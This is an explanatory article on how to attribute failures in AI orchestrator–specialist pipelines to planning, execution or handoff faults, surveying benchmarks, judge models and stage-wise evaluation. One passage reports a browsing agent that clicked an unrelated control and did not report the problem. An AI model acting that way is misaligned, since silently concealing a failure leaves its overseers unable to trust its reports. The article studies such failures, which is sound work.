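# Attributing errors in multi-stage AI pipelines: planning faults and execution faults

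## Orchestrators, specialists and what it means for one of them to be at fault

Many AI systems split a job between a model that plans and other models or tools that do the work. The planning model, called the orchestrator or, in many papers, the planner, is usually a large language model. It interprets the request, breaks it into steps, chooses something to carry out each step and writes the instructions. The specialists, or executors, that carry out the steps may be image generators, web-browsing agents or simple pieces of software. When the finished product is poor, a developer has to decide which part to repair and can rarely tell from the product alone. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for tracing a failure back to a component and a step.

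Suppose a user supplies a spreadsheet and asks for a short illustrated report on a town's electricity use from 2015 to 2025. The orchestrator decides that the report needs a line chart of yearly consumption. It tells a chart generator which column to plot, over which years and with what labels, and the chart generator draws the chart. The task is x, and the orchestrator P turns it into a plan, p = P(x). The plan consists of the steps, their order, the choice of specialist and the wording of the instructions. The specialist E produces the output, y = E(p, x), and a score S(y) measures how good that output is, often as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.

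E takes x as well as p because some specialists receive the user's original request along with their instructions. A chart generator that receives the request can correct a plan that names the wrong years, which it couldn't do from the plan alone.

### Planning, execution and handoff faults

- A planning fault is an error in the plan, given the information available to the orchestrator when it wrote it. The user asked for 2015 to 2025 and the plan says 2005 to 2015. The chart generator can follow this plan perfectly and still draw a useless chart.
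- An execution fault is a specialist's failure to do what a workable instruction asked. The plan names the right column and years, and the chart generator leaves out 2019.
- A handoff fault is a failure in passing work between stages. The instruction says to plot "the consumption column" when the spreadsheet has two, one for households and one for the whole town. Or the orchestrator sends the figures in a format that the chart generator cannot read.

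If the spreadsheet itself contains a wrong figure, and the orchestrator has no information that would reveal the error, a plan that relies on the figure is not at fault.

Planning faults vary considerably in their consequences. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), which treats a plan as a graph of steps joined by dependencies, lists several such faults. A missing dependency lets a step start with incomplete input, while an unnecessary one only wastes time. A plan may also divide the work into steps that are too small, which adds overhead, or too large, which makes failures harder to diagnose. If a single step combines two searches and fails, nobody can tell which search went wrong.

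A survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, reports a division of handoff errors into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. Even with the full record, it can be hard to tell whether the orchestrator or the specialist was at fault. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a failed web search that had to respect a "5-minute walk" limit. The violation came to light at step 19, but it was unclear whether the orchestrator had omitted the limit at step 14 or the browsing agent had neglected it at step 16.

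### Two hard cases

Suppose the orchestrator writes only "draw a clear chart of the trend". A strong chart generator works out from the spreadsheet which column and years to plot, but a weak one plots the wrong data. It is unclear whether the plan or the weak generator is at fault.

*Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) shows that whether a vague plan leads to failure depends partly on the specialist executing it. In one experiment, the researchers made 10.5% of the tool-call sub-steps in plans for tool-using tasks vaguer while keeping their intent. For example, an instruction to create and write a file with a particular tool became "Perform file operation". The success rate of the strongest of three execution methods fell from 79.7% to 72.0%. ReAct, a simpler method that alternates reasoning with action, fell from 69.0% to 65.0%, a drop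 within the reported spread. Even with vague plans, the strongest method beat both weaker methods with precise ones (69.0% and 69.3%).

So a plan is workable only if the specialist that receives the instruction can carry it out. If the orchestrator has a description of the chart generator's limits and requests something beyond them, that is a planning fault. If it has no such description, the mismatch is better classed as a capability gap in the handoff. Some orchestrators learn the limits by experience. In *SCOPE* (2025), a planning system for text-based environments in which an agent gathers and crafts items, a "manager" model sets subgoals for an "employee" model. Over time the manager learned to set easier subgoals that the employee could achieve. A variant with no manager to adjust the plan succeeded only 24% of the time. A plan adjusted in this way may look less ambitious than a textbook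 solution and still be the right plan for that employee.

The other hard case is silent repair. The plan specifies 2005 to 2015, but the chart generator also has the user's request and plots 2015 to 2025. The chart is correct, so S(y) = 1 and the score doesn't reveal the planning fault. If a developer later installs a more literal chart generator, reports start to fail, and the new component appears to be at fault even though the planning fault was already there.

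Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, formalizes this for a chain of planner, executor and critic (a model that reviews the executor's answer). A later stage repairs when it changes a wrong earlier answer to a right one, and harms when it does the reverse. The origin of an error is the earliest stage whose mistake is still present in the final answer. These definitions are easy to apply in Barrak's experiments because every stage answers the same multiple-choice question, so one answer key covers them all. They are harder to apply to a plan for an illustrated report, because there is no answer key to check it against.

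### Why the final score cannot identify the culprit

Assume that any fault in either stage ruins the output and that specialists never repair a bad plan. Let a be the share of tasks for which the orchestrator writes a right plan, and b the share of right plans that the specialist carries out properly. The success rate is then a × b. A system that succeeds 60% of the time could be any of these:

| Right plans (a) | Right plans carried out properly (b) | Success rate | Success rate if planning became perfect | Success rate if execution became perfect |
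|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The fourth column assumes that the specialist would do as well on the newly corrected plans as on the old ones. Correcting the orchestrator's plans would add 40 percentage points to the success rate in the first system and nothing in the last. Running more tasks does not help separate a from b, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of their product. Silent repair makes this harder by adding another unknown, the share r of bad plans that the specialist rescues. Success then becomes ab + (1 − a)r, and a system with a = 50%, b = 90% and r = 30% also scores 60%.

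This difficulty is older than language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied an image-captioning system with three parts: a detector that lists words for what is in the picture, a language model that composes candidate captions, and a reranker that picks one. Human judges found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. When people corrected each part's output by hand, improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, although the system's designers had assumed the opposite.

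### Two meanings of blame

Calling a stage "at fault" can mean that it did its job worse than some standard requires. It can also mean that the stage caused the failure, in the sense that correcting it would have changed the outcome. Lawyers call this causal test the "but for" test.

*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with the plot of the film *Flight*. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying, and the plane goes into a dive. He has broken the rules, but the dive happens because maintenance staff failed to replace a worn part. Similarly, the orchestrator's plan might contain the wrong title for the chart, and the chart generator might return a blank image. The orchestrator made a mistake, but the image would have been blank even with the right title.

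The two meanings also differ in the opposite case, where changing the plan would have saved the run although there was nothing wrong with the plan. Suppose the plan asks for a shaded map, which the chart generator supposedly can draw, and the map comes out garbled. A plan that asked for a bar chart would have produced a good report. When an edited plan rescues a failed run, the edit may therefore have avoided a weak specialist rather than corrected a planning fault. In *DoVer*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a debugging method that edits failed runs and restarts them, some edits revise the plan specifically to avoid a failure.

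Correcting a real fault can make the output worse. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the list was corrected, the language model wrote a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable.

Runs in which both stages fail need more care. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019) separates two causal questions about a faulty component: whether its correct behaviour would have been enough to prevent the failure, and whether its fault was enough to produce the failure even if everything else had behaved correctly. In the system with 75% right plans and 80% proper execution, if the two stages fail independently, 20% of runs have only a wrong plan, 15% have only faulty execution, and 5% have both. The runs with both faults make up an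 eighth of all failures. Correcting one stage alone would not have prevented these failures, so neither stage is at fault under the first question, but either fault alone would have caused the failure, so both are at fault under the second.

Analysts don't always agree on the standard, either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two analysts reading the same failed run. One expects the system to search the web first, while the other accepts starting with code. They blame different steps, and each judgment is reasonable given the analyst's expectations. Expert annotators in that study disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement may arise because analysts are looking for different things. Qi and colleagues complain that the literature often fails to distinguish between the point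 where a failure appears, what triggered it and the component that should be held responsible.

### The decisive error

Most recent work on attribution uses a causal definition of the "decisive error" from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark of failed runs. A mistake qualifies if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving the earlier steps unchanged, would have made the failed run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

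The word "alone" leaves open what happens after step t is corrected. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this comes close to picking the first mistake of any kind, since nothing before it is wrong and everything after it is put right. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. Suppose the plan names the wrong years and the chart generator also drops a year from any input. On the literal reading of Zhang and colleagues, the plan is the decisive error. If the run continues without further correction, fixing the plan still yields a bad chart, so the plan is not decisive. This second approach fits the word "alone" better, and it is the one that can be tested by re-running the pipeline.

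The benchmark's labels do not strictly follow either version. When several agents had erred, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to choose the one that made "the most serious mistake", which requires judging mistakes against a standard.

Other definitions handle some cases differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, allow for runs that no single correction would save, and for those they choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a graded score, because a pass/fail result would not show a partial improvement. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action that makes failure inevitable, which can move the blame to a later step. If a checking stage could have caught the wrong years but missed them, failure became inevitable only at the check, even though correcting the plan would have saved the run.

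All these definitions are easiest to apply when the system plans once and then executes. In many systems, however, the orchestrator plans, a specialist acts, and the orchestrator reads the result and plans again. Ma and colleagues call each round of planning and execution a trial, and point out that every trial can contain its own decisive error. They re-examined 29 failed runs from the benchmark and judged the official label uncertain in 14, nine of which involved several trials. In the first of one run's four trials, the system looked for a web page by scrolling. In the second it tried a calendar, and the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The agent clicked on an unrelated control and did not report the problem, so both the orchestrator and the agent were at fault in that trial. Choosing the earliest decisive step in such a run is a convention,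 and does little to identify which repair would be most useful.

A loop also makes later plans depend on earlier execution. The second plan is P(x, y₁) rather than P(x), where y₁ is the output of the first round, so a bad y₁ can cause a competent orchestrator to plan badly. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that plans a practical task, such as cooking fried rice, and generates video of it step by step, with each generated state feeding the next plan. Switching on the system's memory, with the planning and video models unchanged, raised measured plan accuracy by 7.49%, so plan accuracy in a loop depends partly on components other than the planner.

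Wang, Wu and colleagues propose a rule for assigning fault inside a repeating loop. The orchestrator is at fault if it keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated error signals, and the specialist is at fault if it keeps returning bad results after the orchestrator tries sensible changes. The rule assigns no fault for errors that the system later corrects by itself. It is practical, but it relies on a standard of what a competent orchestrator should do after an error and does not establish that a different command would have worked.

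Investigators can gather several kinds of evidence on these questions. They can read the record of a failed run, or score each stage against its own reference, which is a correct or acceptable output for that stage. They can also run experiments. One is to replace a stage's output with a correct one and run the remaining stages, which also gives a basis for dividing credit between stages. Another is to swap the models that plan and execute. A third is to restart a failed run from a chosen step, with and without a change, enough times to distinguish the effect of the change from chance.

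## Attribution by reading the record of a failed run

Most agent systems log each run, recording the agents' messages, tool calls and results in order. The simplest way to attribute a failure is to read the log, trace the error in the final output back to the step where it first appears, and check what information that step had. If the chart of electricity use covers 2005 to 2015 instead of 2015 to 2025, the reader looks up the instruction that the chart generator received. The orchestrator made the error if the instruction gave the wrong years, and the chart generator made it if the instruction gave the right ones.

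The reader may be a person or a language model, which researchers call a judge when it does this job. Reading the record doesn't require changing or repeating the run, so it works even on a run that nobody can reproduce.

### Counting failures by hand

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) made an early hand count of failures by stage in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*. They tested LLMCompiler, a 2023 system that calls several tools in parallel. Its planner writes a graph of tasks, its executor runs them with tools such as search and a calculator, and a language model composes the answer from the results. On questions that need several linked tool calls, the system failed 36 times, or in 10.6% of cases. The researchers attributed 8% of the failures to the planner, 64% to the executor and 28% to the final answer step, which works out to 3, 23 and 10 failures.

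The planner's errors included giving a task the wrong input identifier, so that the task used the result of the wrong earlier task. In the executor, the math tool chose the wrong attribute or mishandled a unit conversion. The final step sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good data, for example by failing to pick the smallest of the collected values.

On these figures, a developer should work on the tools before the planner. But the count has no category for handoff faults. A math tool that chooses the wrong attribute may have misread a clear instruction or received a vague one, and these faults need different repairs. The planner also had five worked examples for this kind of question. Kim and colleagues attribute the small number of planning errors to such examples and to good tool descriptions, so a planner facing unfamiliar tasks could do much worse. A count of failed runs also leaves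 out every bad plan that a specialist silently repaired.

A more recent review, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), records more than one problem per run. Reviewers examined 263 failures using the request, the agent's actions, its file changes and the results of running the code. They gave each failure a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the later outcome. One primary label covers agents that never found the relevant code, and another covers agents that wrote working logic but did not connect it to the interface people use. Secondary labels cover separate problems in checking and repair, such as continuing to patch files that were already broken. The secondary labels keep information that a single label would discard, but the reviewers still had to judge whether the early mistake explained the outcome.

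### Language models as judges

Reading logs by hand is slow, and Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to find out whether language models could do it instead. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of its 184 runs, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled automatically. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge:

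- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 50 steps takes about six decisions.

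The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. Wang and colleagues later reported in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* that, on the automatically assembled teams, random guessing found the right agent 29.1% of the time and the right step 19.1% of the time. All-at-once judging scored 61.1% and 13.5%, which is better than guessing for the agent but worse for the step.

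To separate planning faults from execution faults, a developer needs to know which step went wrong as well as which agent. On the Magentic-One runs, the all-at-once judge named the right agent 50.0% of the time but the right step only 5.2% of the time. In roughly nine out of ten cases where it blamed the right agent, it pointed to the wrong step. An orchestrator may issue dozens of instructions in a run, so a developer who learns only that one of them was bad still has most of the diagnosis left to do.

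Showing the judge the correct answer to the task does not reliably help. In *AgenTracer* (2025), GPT-4.1's step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams was 29.5% with the answer and 21.9% without. But on the Magentic-One runs, Qwen3-Coder scored 8.6% with the answer and 13.8% without.

Small changes to the prompt made a larger difference. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance the human annotators had followed. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%. Some of its earlier errors may have come from miscounting steps or misunderstanding which error it was supposed to identify.

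### Doubtful labels

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark's labels. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of its runs and found 14 labels doubtful, most often because a single run contained several trials. In five of the 14, the orchestrator and a sub-agent shared the fault. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

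The five shared faults matter most for distinguishing planning faults from execution faults. A label that lists only one of the two agents is incomplete, and a judge that names the other receives no credit.

Ma and colleagues also scored two judges separately on the clear and doubtful cases. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 44% of the clear cases and 24% of the doubtful ones, while GPT-5 found it in 53% and 7%. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o where the label was clear and worse where it was doubtful, which suggests that some of its "wrong" answers were reasonable. However, the samples are so small that a single run can change a score by about seven percentage points. The reviewers also began to doubt the labels by comparing them with judges' answers, so they may have been more likely to doubt a label when a judge disagreed with it.

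MP-Bench is a benchmark by In and colleagues, who object to the idea that there is a single right answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts independently reviewed every step in 289 failed runs and marked those they thought contributed to the failure. For each marked step, they explained why and described what the agent should have done instead. The benchmark then ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. Steps that all three marked are the first candidates for repair, since a step that only one marked may depend on that expert's idea of a good strategy.

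When In and colleagues sampled a judge's answers several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. The researchers conclude that language models did poorly on earlier benchmarks largely because each case was assumed to have a single answer. That conclusion goes too far, because a judge has more chances to be right when it gives several answers and several count as acceptable. Also, in Ma and colleagues' small sample, GPT-5 still missed almost half of the cases with clear labels.

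### A rule for loops

Runs in which the system repeats itself are especially hard to read, because the orchestrator and the executor both appear in every round. In CHIEF, the attribution method that Wang and colleagues propose, a language model first divides the log into subtasks, describes what success in each would require, and looks for steps that fall short. Where it finds a loop, it groups the repeated steps and examines what the orchestrator did after each error. CHIEF blames the orchestrator if it kept repeating itself despite the errors, and the executor if the orchestrator tried sound new strategies that kept failing.

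Wang and colleagues give an example of each. In one run, the browsing agent reported that version 1 of something was obsolete and supplied a link to version 2, but the orchestrator kept sending it back to version 1, so the orchestrator was at fault. In the other run, the orchestrator asked for a place in a given area that was open 24 hours and offered self-service printing. The browsing agent ignored the self-service requirement. The orchestrator noticed and restated the requirements, but the browsing agent made a similar mistake, and Wang and colleagues blame it for the failure.

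The printing example is ambiguous because it depends on whether the reader counts a firmer version of an instruction as a new strategy. A strict reader could argue that the orchestrator repeated the same command when it restated the requirements, and blame it for not trying something else, such as having the agent check each candidate for self-service printing.

The rule gives the wrong answer for the Magentic-One run in which the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The orchestrator had just switched from scrolling to using a calendar, and the result was still bad, so under the rule only the executor is at fault. Ma and colleagues judged both the orchestrator and the executor to be at fault.

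Under the rule, the executor is arguably not to blame for failing to carry out an impossible instruction, because such an instruction isn't a sound strategy. The orchestrator isn't to blame either, because it did not repeat itself. The rule therefore needs another category for instructions that are new and unworkable, and it needs to allow for shared fault.

CHIEF as a whole did well on Who&When. Given the correct answers, it found the right agent in 77.6% of the Magentic-One runs and the right step in 29.3%. On the automatically assembled teams, it scored 76.8% and 52.0%. Its last stage, which contains the loop rule, raised step accuracy on those teams from 34.1%. That stage also contains three other checks, including one that traces bad data to its origin, so the gain doesn't show how much the loop rule contributes. Wang and colleagues call the stage "counterfactual attribution", but the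 judge only reasons about what a correction would have done, without re-running anything.

### Planting a known error

When nobody can be certain where a natural failure began, one solution is to cause failures deliberately. *AgenTracer* used this idea to produce training data, labeling failures by replaying runs with changes and by injecting faults with a program. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this data. According to figures that Wang and colleagues collected, the model, without seeing the correct answer, found the right step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs and 37.3% of the automatically assembled ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 6.9% and 25.9%.

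*Who&When Pro*, a benchmark published in 2026, applies the idea on a larger scale. Its construction pipeline takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, injects one error there and lets the system continue. The pipeline keeps the altered run only if that run fails. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and three modalities, including text and video. Exact replay takes some care because a website may have changed since the original run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that the pipeline uses stored tool results and checks on browser replay.

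These labels are much more reliable than a reader's opinion because the researchers know what they changed, and the original run succeeded, so nothing before the chosen step had made failure unavoidable. But a language model may behave differently each time it continues from the same point, so an altered run could occasionally have failed without the planted error. *DeFA* (2026), which tests another attribution method on the benchmark, also notes that some of the benchmark's runs have several acceptable answers.

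*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results of late 2026. It uses a small trained network to rank the steps from a language model's internal activations, recorded as the model processes the log, rather than asking the model for a verdict. The table compares ReCast's step accuracy with that of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026, on natural failures from *Who&When* and planted ones from *Who&When Pro*.

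| Method | Natural failures, automatically assembled teams | Natural failures, Magentic-One | Planted failures, text runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

Reading step by step nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on planted failures but barely changed it on natural ones. This is probably because a planted error follows sound work, so a judge that stops at the first visible mistake will often be right. Natural runs can contain harmless early mistakes, and the same judge will stop at one of those.

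ReCast's lead on natural failures is somewhat uncertain because CHIEF's scores vary between reports. Jin and colleagues measured CHIEF at 39.8% on the automatically assembled teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash, while CHIEF's developers had reported 45.6% with another model and no access to the correct answers. On the Magentic-One runs, which are longer and have a standing orchestrator, ReCast still picks the wrong step two-thirds of the time.

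### What planted errors may miss

The 91.4% figure needs particular caution, because planted errors can leave traces that have nothing to do with why the run failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such traces in the two text systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agents' reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it only one step at a time, so it could not detect contradictions with earlier steps, which are often the only sign of a mistake. In one example, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that it had not found the book.

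The classifier still found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent for text games, and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of smolagents, a general agent framework. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found the error in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs. The pipeline plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the resulting reasoning seems to have a recognisable style. Removing the most obvious recurring phrases lowered the classifier's ALFAgent score only slightly, to 98.4%.

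ALFAgent's logs contained an even simpler clue, because the agent's reasoning stopped appearing after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning correctly located the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two language models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned where the reasoning stopped rather than how to find a mistake. When the researchers filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of untrained judges fell by at most 9.

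Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, but it could have learned similar clues. For this comparison, Jin and colleagues trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, and the smolagents runs make up more than half of the benchmark's text runs. Learning such clues would help explain why ReCast's accuracy is so much lower on natural failures.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, allows a more direct comparison because it mixes 108 planted failures with 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier did better on planted failures (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The overall score alone would therefore mislead someone choosing between them.

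The type of task explains some of that gap, since all the coding failures in the test were planted and most of the agentic failures were natural. Within the agentic tasks, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Xu and Gao therefore ran another test on 468 agentic failures. When the failures were planted, a classifier given the words of each turn scored 64.2%, compared with 44.6% for one given only features such as the turn's length and position. On natural failures, it had no such advantage (58.1% against 63.1%). Planted errors seem to have telltale wording, even within one kind of task.

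Even if planted errors were better disguised, the method would leave out tasks that the system can never do, because planting requires a run that succeeded. A developer concerned about planning would especially want to include those tasks, since the orchestrator may be unable to divide up the work. A single planted error also differs from a failure caused jointly by a vague plan and a weak specialist, or by a series of small deviations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown CHIEF to work on failures that accumulate through small deviations. Planted errors are a good test of whether a judge can find a known mistake, but a high score on them doesn't establish how well the judge will do on a system's own failures.

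### Causes outside the log

Even a perfect reader can only use what the log records. An orchestrator or specialist typically calls a tool by writing a structured instruction, which other software translates and passes to the tool. The log may record what the model sent but not what the tool received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 102 failures. Human reviewers attributed 56 of them to this path between model and tool. An all-at-once judge attributed 97 to the language model and none to the path.

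Step-by-step judging was hardly better than guessing. It correctly attributed 29 of the 56 path failures, but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to the path. Another procedure, which used no language model, checked how the receiving software had interpreted each call. It identified 54 of the 56 path failures, with one false alarm.

In the electricity example, suppose the orchestrator sends figures for all eleven years, but the software that passes them to the chart generator drops the last column. The log contains a good instruction and a chart with a year missing, so a reader would reasonably blame the chart generator. Recording the input that the chart generator receives would reveal the handoff fault.

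The task can be defective too. If a coding benchmark's tests reject a correct program, the run counts as a failure even though the plan and its execution were both correct. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a system that attributes failures on a software engineering benchmark and allows for defects in the task. Human annotators agreed closely on these attributions, with a kappa of 0.929. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.) By contrast, experts often disagreed on MP-Bench. Choosing a broad category of cause is probably easier than choosing a step, and in software a reader can often settle a dispute by running the code.

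The researchers gave three judge models three levels of access: the text of the run, read-only access to its files, or a sandbox in which the judge could execute code and run tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833. Executing code helped some models more than others. A judge that runs a test is doing more than reading, since it can check whether a program really fails as it appears to in the log.

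Weaker judges in that study tended to attribute the agent's errors to the task. The all-at-once judge in the tool-call study did the opposite, attributing almost every failure to the model. Either bias would distort a tally of planning and execution faults, and running the same judge on more logs would not correct it. Before relying on such a tally, a developer should compare the judge's verdicts with hand labels on a sample of runs from the same system.

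### Treating a diagnosis as a hypothesis

A judge that isn't right the first time can still be useful if a developer can check several candidates. Jin and colleagues report that on 85 runs from TraceElephant, another benchmark of failed runs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 35.7% of the time and in the top five 78.0% of the time. Chance could account for much of the second figure, since a single random guess was right 12.6% of the time and five different guesses could therefore include the labelled step in up to about 63% of runs. Still, the ranking gives a developer a better order for checking steps than a random one.

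Comparing many runs can locate the error more accurately than reading one. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* repeats a failed task many times and compares the logs statistically. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this method found the labelled step in 41.4% of the Magentic-One runs, against 29.3% for CHIEF, but used nearly eight times as many tokens. On the automatically assembled teams, it scored 23.8%, against CHIEF's 52.0%.

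All these scores measure agreement with a label, and most labels for natural failures are the opinions of people who read the log. If a judge concludes that the wrong years in the plan ruined the electricity report, that is a good hypothesis, but nobody can confirm it from the log, which doesn't show what the chart generator would have drawn if it had received the right years. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore scores a diagnosis by what happens when the run resumes with a changed action.

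## Scoring each stage against its own reference

Anyone who reads a log has to decide what each agent should have done, and experts often disagree about that. A developer can settle part of the question before the run by writing down an acceptable output for each stage. For the report on electricity use, such a stage reference could be:

- A gold plan, which is a complete plan that a person has written or approved. It says to take the whole-town column, plot it as a line chart from 2015 to 2025 and then write the text.
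- A set of constraints that any acceptable plan must meet, such as covering all eleven years, with everything else left open.
- A checkable end state, such as an image file that shows eleven data points, whatever route led to it.

Comparing a plan with a gold plan allows the closest comparison but penalizes other plans that would work equally well. Checking only the end state avoids this problem because any route to it counts as correct, but a failed check doesn't show which stage went wrong.

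### Was the plan right, and did the output match it?

With a reference for each stage, a developer can check the plan against the task and, separately, the output against the plan. Plan fidelity is how closely the output matches the plan the specialist received, even if that plan was wrong. If the orchestrator mistakenly asks for 2005 to 2015, a chart of those years still has high fidelity. Checking the chart against the user's request instead would attribute the orchestrator's mistake to the chart generator. In image generation, the same check compares a picture with its prompt.

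| | Output matches the plan | Output departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan right for the task** | Neither stage is at fault. If the report is still poor, check the references and the final score. | Execution fault if the instruction was workable; handoff fault if it was ambiguous or unreadable. |
| **Plan wrong for the task** | Planning fault. Nobody yet knows whether the specialist could carry out a right plan. | If the result is good, the specialist silently repaired the plan. If it is poor, both stages may be at fault. |

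Low fidelity is not always a reason to repair the specialist. If the chart generator is silently correcting bad plans, making it follow them more closely would make the reports worse. Even when the plan is right, the departure from it may be a missing gridline that did not contribute to the poor score.

### Waterfall evaluation

One way to use stage references is to score the stages in order and drop each failed case before scoring the next stage. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes such a procedure, which its engineers built for a large business client. In the client's system, a router chooses which agents should handle a query, which is part of an orchestrator's job. The agents then retrieve documents and write an answer. For each test query, subject experts labeled the right agents, documents and passages and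 wrote a reference answer.

The engineers score routing first, then retrieval on only the queries that reached the right agents, and finally the answers. This avoids penalizing a retrieval agent for failing to find documents on a question it should never have received. Microsoft reports that routing accuracy rose from the 70% range to the high 80s as the team worked through the most damaging kinds of routing error.

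The drawback is that the later scores cover only a selected set of queries. Suppose a test set has 50 simple and 50 complex queries. The retrieval agent finds the right documents for 80% of the simple queries that reach it and 40% of the complex ones. The developer then installs a router that handles complex queries better, without changing the retrieval agent.

| | Simple | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
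| Old router: sent to the right agent | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Old router: right documents found | 36 of 45 | 10 of 25 | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| New router: sent to the right agent | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| New router: right documents found | 36 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 54 of 90 (60%) |

The retrieval score falls from 66% to 60% although the retrieval agent hasn't changed and the whole system now succeeds on eight more queries. A developer who looked only at the stage scores might try to fix the retrieval agent. The old score was inflated because the old router had removed half of the complex queries.

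The same problem affects the formula a × b for a planner and an executor. The share b is measured only on tasks with correct plans, which may be easier than the rest. In this example, multiplying the new routing rate of 90% by the old retrieval score of 66% predicts 59 successes, but there are only 54. The prediction can also be too low, if the router fails mostly on queries whose documents are easy to find.

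Reporting simple and complex queries separately would reveal this problem. A substitution run is a more general solution. It supplies the correct route for every query and scores retrieval on all of them.

A waterfall also does not detect silent repair, where a later stage produces a good answer despite a routing error, because scoring stops once a query is misrouted. The developer has to decide whether to continue scoring when a query needs two agents but reaches only one.

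### A study of web agents

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) scored planning against a reference and then tested execution with the reference plans. They used 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, an existing benchmark of tasks on live websites. One task is to find the GameStop shop closest to a given zip code and set it as the home store.

The benchmark includes experts' notes on the points an agent must reach in each task. The researchers used GPT-5 nano to turn these notes into plans, then checked the plans by hand and corrected steps that were incomplete, badly phrased or too specific. The final plans average about three steps.

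GPT-5 nano then wrote its own plans for the same tasks, both in ordinary language and in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for specifying what must be true before each step and what the step changes. A language model compared these plans with the human ones.

| | Ordinary language | Structured (PDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a perfect match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
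| Human steps only partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

To test execution, Aghzal and colleagues had GPT-5 nano carry out the human plans on the websites. It completed every step of the plan in 38.5% of cases and achieved the user's goal in 36.4%. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 29.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. GPT-5 nano's own structured plans performed only slightly worse than the human ones, so with this executor, better execution could improve results much more than better plans could. The researchers conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

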